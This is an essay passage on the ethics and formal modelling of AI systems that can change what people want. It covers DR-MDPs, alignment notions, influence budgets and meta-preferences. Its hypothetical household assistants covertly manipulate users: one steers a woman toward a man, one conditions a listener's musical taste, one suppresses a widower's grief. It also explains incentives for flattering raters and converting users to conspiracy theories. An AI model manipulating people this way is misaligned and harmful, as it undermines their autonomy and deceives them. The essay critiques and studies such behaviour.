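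Manipulation may be wrong even when it doesn't hurt anyone, so an assistant could be open to criticism even if its users are all content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which manipulation helps someone. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and when she is tempted to go back, a friend manipulates her into staying away. It is difficult to accuse him of undermining her autonomy, because he is helping her keep to her own decision. Most people would probably forgive him but still think it would have been better to find another way.

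The philosopher Claudia Mills explains why manipulation may bother people even when it benefits them. She writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason serves him as well as a good one if it works. He is operating the other person, even if she benefits. To respect her, he would have to treat her as someone who can judge the matter for herself. For an AI, that means at least being open about its aim, using means that engage the person's judgement, and giving her a real chance to refuse the influence or undo it.

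Gorin's liar gave people good reasons and left them free to ignore his advice, but he wasn't open about his aim. An AI can be open about its aim without announcing every move. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves a good deal of manipulation, and may even require it. But when a man puts on a good shirt for dinner, his date knows roughly what he is hoping for, whereas Ines had no reason to think that her assistant had an aim.

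Even if the assistant had to play something in the car, and any choice would have affected Ines's mood, it still needed to justify steering her towards Piet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point in response to defenders of nudges, who argue that some influence is unavoidable. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

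Zaire's case shows that openness is not enough. She knew what the advertisers wanted, but she learned nothing from their pictures about whether she would be glad to have a child. An afternoon with a friend's baby might have affected her feelings just as strongly, and she would have learned something from it. An appeal to emotion can also engage someone's judgement. Noggle imagines a person who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a friend will feel how much their suffering matters. The description stirs the friend's feelings and draws his attention to something he has reason to care about. Ines, by contrast, learned nothing about Piet from the songs in the car. With tastes, the only reason to like something may be what it has to offer, and Dov would have to hear that for himself.

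A chance to refuse is real only if the person is able to use it. If a rival keeps offering drinks to a recovering alcoholic, she could in theory turn down every one, but the rival chose drink because she would find it so hard to refuse. An AI that can detect when its user is lonely or tired should avoid asking her at those moments for permission to change her emotions or tastes. It should also ask before the change begins, and afterwards it should leave open any way to reverse the change and not keep reinforcing it.

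An assistant that respected Henrik could have offered, in the week of the funeral, to fill his days if he wanted company, and told him he could change his mind at any time. He might have been grateful for a neighbour with a broken fence on some evenings and asked the assistant to turn off the radio on others.

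## Rules for an AI that can change what people want

To build such an assistant, an engineer would have to state its objective in terms a training process can use. Most training methods represent what a person wants with one fixed reward function. Armstrong's regret measure also scores everything by a single reward function, R. An assistant that can change someone's tastes and moods needs a model in which those tastes and moods can change.

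### Making the person part of the model

AI researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues replaced the single reward function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

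- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as which record is playing.
- Θ is the set of states the person's mind can be in. Each state θ covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her tastes, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
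- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world. Each version of her can also score any step, including steps she takes in a different frame of mind. For example, she can disapprove on Sunday of something she enjoyed on Saturday night.

The model doesn't specify which version of a person should score the AI's actions. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have. To tell the AI what to do in such a case, somebody has to add a formula that turns the whole history into one number. Treating the person's frame of mind as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function, doesn't avoid the choice, because somebody must still decide how that function should score a step that two versions of the person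 would score differently.

### Baroque or noise

An invented example shows how much the choice of formula matters. At the start, a listener values a period of baroque music at 2 and a period of noise music, which is mostly distortion and feedback, at 1. Over two periods, an AI can either play her baroque throughout, or play noise throughout and condition her to value it at 5 in the second period.

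By the tastes she starts with, baroque scores 2 + 2 = 4 and noise 1 + 1 = 2, so the AI should play baroque. By her tastes at each moment, baroque still scores 4, but noise scores 1 + 5 = 6. By the tastes she ends with under each plan, baroque scores 4 and noise 5 + 5 = 10, because she now rates the first period of noise 5, although she barely enjoyed it at the time. The music and the conditioning are the same in all three calculations, so whether the AI leaves her taste alone or remakes it depends on which calculation its designer chose.

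Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same before and after the conditioning. If the AI had only made her more generous with points, the 6 would be no improvement on the 4. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight formulas, which they call notions of alignment. The table applies them to the listener, assuming that her tastes would have stayed the same without the AI and that baroque is worth 2 to her after the conditioning.

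| Notion | How it judges a plan | Baroque | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | By her tastes at the start | 4 | 2 |
| Real-time reward | By her tastes at each moment | 4 | 6 |
| Final reward | By her tastes at the end | 4 | 10 |
| Natural shifts | By the tastes she would have had without the AI | 4 | 2 |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but her tastes must develop as they would have without the AI | 4 | Forbidden |
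| Myopic | By the present period only | 2 | 1 |
| Privileged reward | By whichever tastes the designer considers correct | 4 | 2 or 10 |
| ParetoUD | Must be at least as good as inaction by all the tastes she could come to have | Allowed | Depends on what inaction means |

Training a recommender to maximise clicks over many sessions is close to using real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to using final reward, and gives the chatbot an incentive to win raters over, for instance by flattering them.

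Real-time reward becomes more dangerous as the AI plans further ahead. If the listener had only one period, the AI would play baroque, because noise would score 1 and the conditioning would have no time to raise that score. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two reward functions, where a person who switches to the new one can't switch back. If the altered person's average score can be higher than the unaltered person's, the highest-scoring plan over a long enough period is to alter her.

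A system that plans only a short way ahead, by contrast, will serve clickbait because it ignores the later harm. A reader enjoys the headline, then loses trust in the site and enjoys everything on it less. YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid this.

Initial reward protects the listener, but it can also trap people in the preferences they start with. It would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started out as one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Initial reward can even push someone away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In a case they adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. If his assistant got him to write, he would hate the life and score it at −10 in every period. Yet his initial ambition implies that the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one.

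Natural shifts gives the same result, because Derek would have gone on admiring poets if the assistant had left him alone. Final reward gives a stranger one: the assistant keeps him writing until the last period and then stops, so that his old ambition returns in time for him to approve of it all. Real-time reward leaves Derek alone, but it also makes converting Bob to conspiracy theories worthwhile whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps. One could argue that a great ambition matters more than enjoyment and that Derek should write. Carroll and colleagues accept that readers may disagree with their verdicts on particular cases.

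Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right tastes, but the model gives no way to identify them. The constrained notion avoids all influence, and in most of the examples the AI can do no better under it than take no action.

Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to allow influence that is plainly good. A plan qualifies if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. The AI then picks a qualifying plan for which no other qualifying plan scores at least as high under all these functions and higher under at least one. Whether the AI may condition the listener depends on what happens if it does nothing. If the alternative is silence, worth 0, both plans qualify and neither improves on the other, so the AI may condition her. If she would have put on her own baroque records, the noise plan scores 2 against 4 by her original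 tastes, so it doesn't qualify and the AI may not condition her.

ParetoUD often permits only inaction. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Under ParetoUD, the trainer does not nudge her. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so no formula that uses only that structure can recommend nudging her without also recommending that the AI convert Bob.

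Carroll and colleagues conclude that each notion either permits influence that people would reject or is too cautious to be very useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. Researchers have also proposed several ways to keep a simple objective and limit the AI's influence separately.

### Who defines natural drift

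People's tastes change even without AI, so one could penalise an AI only for changes beyond those. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed this idea in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Before releasing a recommender, a company would train a model on past records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how the new system would change their preferences. The company would then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes it has reason to trust. Their main candidate for a safe shift is the natural shift, which is how preferences would have changed without the recommender. They approximate it with a recommender that chooses at random.

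They measure the difference by scoring the same items twice:

D = Σ_t E[r_t(u_t) − r_t(u_t^safe)]

Here r_t(u_t) is how much the user, as changed by the system, values the item chosen at time t, and r_t(u_t^safe) is how much she would have valued it if the system had not changed her. For the listener, two periods of noise are worth 1 + 5 = 6 with conditioning and would have been worth 1 + 1 = 2 without it, so D is 4. For baroque, D is zero. If the designer subtracts D from the real-time score, noise falls to 2, below baroque's 4.

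In a simulation, a recommender that planned ahead drove all users' preferences to the same point, and a myopic one did so less strongly. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. By the researchers' measure, the myopic system did 40% worse than one penalised for shifting preferences, and the system that planned ahead did 35% worse than the myopic one. Because the users were simulated, these figures don't show how real people's tastes would respond.

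The weak point is the word "natural". A random selection still comes from a catalogue that somebody put together, so a user of a site that stocks mostly violent films would "naturally" drift towards violent films. The right comparison is even less clear for a household assistant. Without the AI, Dov might have heard no free jazz at all, or a patient friend might have won him over within the year. In the second case, Dov would naturally have come to love free jazz anyway, so the measure gives little reason to object to the conditioning.

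Whether a baseline is suitable also depends on what it preserves. For Henrik, it preserves the grief he would have felt without the AI, provided the model includes his feelings. But another widower, left to himself, might have started drinking, and the same kind of baseline would penalise an AI for helping him stop. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination. Carroll and colleagues also accept in their 2022 paper that their method will penalise some harmless systems, since no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete. A baseline can show where a person was heading, but a preference isn't good just because it has a natural origin, and the same would have been true of Beth's new values if a storm had helped to produce them.

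Even without any AI, it is hard to tell a change of mind from random variation. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Over three to five sessions within about two weeks, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning, for instance by considering fewer facts about the patients. Others' answers varied with no clear pattern, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. An AI that treated every change as natural development would preserve a good deal of random variation.

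The assistant could instead keep updating its model of the person, but the speed of the updates also affects that person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models this with two equations. If V is what a user values and M is the assistant's model of it, the model updates by M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t), and the assistant's influence changes the user's values by α(M − V). Suppose Dov's liking for free jazz rises from 0 to 1 after a concert. With λ = 0.1, the assistant's estimate rises only to 0.1. With α = 0.2, its influence then lowers his liking by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The assistant isn't trying to change him, but it does so because its model still mostly reflects his old tastes.

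### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran think it unrealistic to prevent AI from influencing preferences, and propose to limit how much it may do so. They compare the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

θ_t is the state of her preferences at time t, E is an average over possible outcomes, and d is a distance measure. The AI may use a policy only if Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t. B limits the total influence, and δ_max limits the influence at each step.

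In the example, the listener's liking for noise is 1 in the first period under either plan. In the second period, it is 5 if the AI conditions her and 1 if it doesn't. The total gap between the plans is 4, so a budget of 3 rules out the conditioning.

Unfortunately, it rules out good teaching too. Suppose the AI spends the first period explaining how noise musicians build up layers of sound and what to listen for. She becomes curious, asks for more, and values noise at 5 in the second period. The gap is again 4, so a budget of 3 rules out the lesson, while a budget of 5 allows both the lesson and the conditioning. No value of B allows the lesson but rules out the conditioning, because the formula measures only how far her preferences move, regardless of how the AI changed them.

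Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor instead of no intervention. If a good tutor would have raised her liking to 5, the AI's lesson uses none of the budget, but neither does conditioning that raises it to 5. If the AI taught better than the tutor and raised it to 8, the extra improvement would count against the AI.

The constraint also has some odd effects that its purpose doesn't require. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on each step to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is the whole gap at time t, not the latest addition to it. The cap therefore limits how far she can ever be from the baseline, even if she moves slowly. Because the budget adds up the gap over time, a small lasting change can also use more of it than a large brief one. Measured monthly, a change of 1 point that lasts forty years uses 480 units, while a change of 8 points that lasts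 a year uses 96. A lifelong love of reading could therefore use more of the budget than a year of obsession. And because the formula compares averages, a method equally likely to make her love noise or loathe it might not count as a change at all. A designer could fix this last problem by comparing whole distributions, and the speed problem by capping how much the gap changes at each step.

A budget still has a practical advantage because it limits the damage from bad changes without anyone having to decide which changes are good. It also supports another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, that the person would endorse the whole course of events when looking back at the end. If that were the only constraint, an AI could easily satisfy it by making the person approve, but a cap on influence makes this harder. Their constraint on factual errors would not have helped Henrik, Ines or Dov, whose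 assistants told no lies.

### Asking what changes a person wants

A budget treats the lesson and the conditioning alike, but the listener may be able to tell them apart. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone will never separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually won him over with recipes would help him, while one that always hid mushroom dishes would preserve a dislike he wants to lose.

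One proposal is that a recommender that can predict how an item will change a user should ask her before showing it. Film ratings already do something similar by warning viewers about what a film contains. The system could also show a user the tastes it has inferred for her. If it lists her as a fan of 1970s musicals, she could confirm that or say that she was only watching them with her mother.

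Carroll and colleagues' formal model, the DR-MDP, can accommodate some of this. It lets a person score the AI's actions but doesn't let her explicitly score a change from one of her reward functions to another. They suggest adding such scores. Suppose the listener minds being conditioned without her agreement and scores it at −3. If each moment is scored by her tastes at that moment, the noise plan then gets 1 + 5 − 3 = 3, while baroque gets 4.

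But the AI may be able to change that score too. If it first spent a few weeks persuading her that only timid people worry about where their tastes come from, the −3 might shrink to 0, and the noise plan would again score highest. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could target a user's meta-preferences and so change her preferences with her apparent permission, and they say nobody knows how easy this would be.

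Recording a user's meta-preferences before the AI has had any influence could protect them. This is sensible for a few months, but over twenty years it would hold her to views she formed when she was much younger. Another option is to ask how she wants her meta-preferences to change, but the AI might influence that answer too. Meta-preferences are therefore more useful when the AI isn't trying to change them and other people ask her about them from time to time.

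### Fanatics and yes-men

Perhaps one could detect an AI's interference from the effort it puts in. Armstrong explores this in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He imagines an AI that has been told to satisfy human preferences but can also change them. Such an AI has an incentive to get people to agree to whichever goal it can most easily score highly on.

Suppose an AI can get 10 points from a user who cares only about golf and 9 from one who cares only about chess. It turns its user into a golf fanatic. The designers then change the scale so that chess is worth 11, and the AI turns him into a chess fanatic. The change would have made no difference to his hobbies if the AI couldn't influence him. Armstrong proposes that in an honest process, people's final values don't depend sensitively on such details of the AI's initial goals. When they do, the AI is probably working hard to produce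 one particular kind of person, whom Armstrong calls an engineered fanatic.

This test would catch two of the three household assistants. If Ines's assistant had rated another climber slightly above Piet, she would probably be in love with that climber instead. Dov would now prefer bluegrass if his assistant had started with a slight preference for it.

However, Armstrong himself found a problem with the test. Instead of a fanatic, the AI could produce a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests. A yes-man is useful for almost any goal, so the AI would produce one whatever the scale and still pass the test. The test has the same weakness in Henrik's case, though he is not a yes-man. An assistant that aims at contentment has a reason to prevent his grief however its designers weigh his sleep against his friendships, so small changes in its goals don't change the result.

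The test can also raise false alarms. A piano teacher who likes Schumann a little more than Brahms may teach a generation of pupils to love Schumann. Their taste depends sensitively on hers, but most people wouldn't call her a manipulator. The test is better at showing who determined an outcome than whether they did anything wrong. Armstrong also admits that optimisation power, the quantity he wants to detect, is hard to define.

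### Norms for a role

The piano teacher seems innocent partly because shaping her pupils' taste is her job, and they know it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging AI systems in a similar way. It argues that preferences are the wrong target because people form them from deeper values and reasons. When someone's preferences change because she has learned something, the later ones are at least better informed. But if they change through drift, choice or a transformative experience, neither set is better informed, and an AI can't tell from the preferences alone which to serve.

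An AI should therefore follow the norms for its role, and the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows exactly what a person wants. It helps her make informed decisions when she faces hard choices, and doesn't try to optimise her life. It lets her values grow through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, who would include Piet.

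This differs less from current practice than it sounds. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers are already teaching norms, though the developers describe it as matching preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest a design that would reduce an AI's incentive to break such norms. An AI that adds up its rewards across different situations has an incentive to steer its user into situations where rewards come easily. It could instead rank outcomes within each situation but not between situations. If we extend the idea to tastes, the AI would play baroque to someone who loves baroque and noise to someone who loves noise, but would have no incentive to change either listener's taste. It might still do so by accident, and Zhi-Xuan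 and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

The ideal of a good assistant doesn't yet give much guidance on grief, love or musical taste, because people disagree about what counts as manipulating or restricting someone. Familiar human roles give more specific guidance. A music teacher may try to change a pupil's taste, because the pupil signed up for that, but she shouldn't secretly give him pleasant drugs while he listens. A matchmaker may introduce two people and praise each to the other, but her clients would be furious to learn that she had let them meet only when they were well rested. A grief counsellor may ease a widower's pain when he asks, but she would be failing at her job if she prevented him from ever feeling it. A radio presenter may play whatever he likes, because any listener can turn the radio off.

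By these standards, the household assistants acted as teacher, matchmaker and counsellor though nobody had given them those jobs. A reasonable norm would let an assistant take on such a role only when the person asks it to or accepts its offer, and would require it to keep to the methods that role allows and to stop when the person says so. The listener's assistant would then play baroque because she likes baroque, without having to decide whether 6 is more than 4. It could still offer her a noise record and say why some people love it.

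Unlike a budget, norms can take account of how an AI changes someone. People can also debate them publicly before the AI influences anyone. But someone still has to choose which norms to apply, because they vary. In some families a matchmaker has far more authority than Ines would accept, and in some communities a widower owes his neighbours a public show of mourning. Companies also invent roles to suit themselves. A firm that sells an app as a devoted companion can claim that making users fall in love is part of the role, so the firm shouldn't be the only one to define it.

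Human norms also assume human limits. Nobody needed a rule against a radio presenter playing free jazz to each listener a minute before they hear from a friend, because no presenter could do it. An AI that can do it needs the listener's agreement to the timing as well as to the choice of music.
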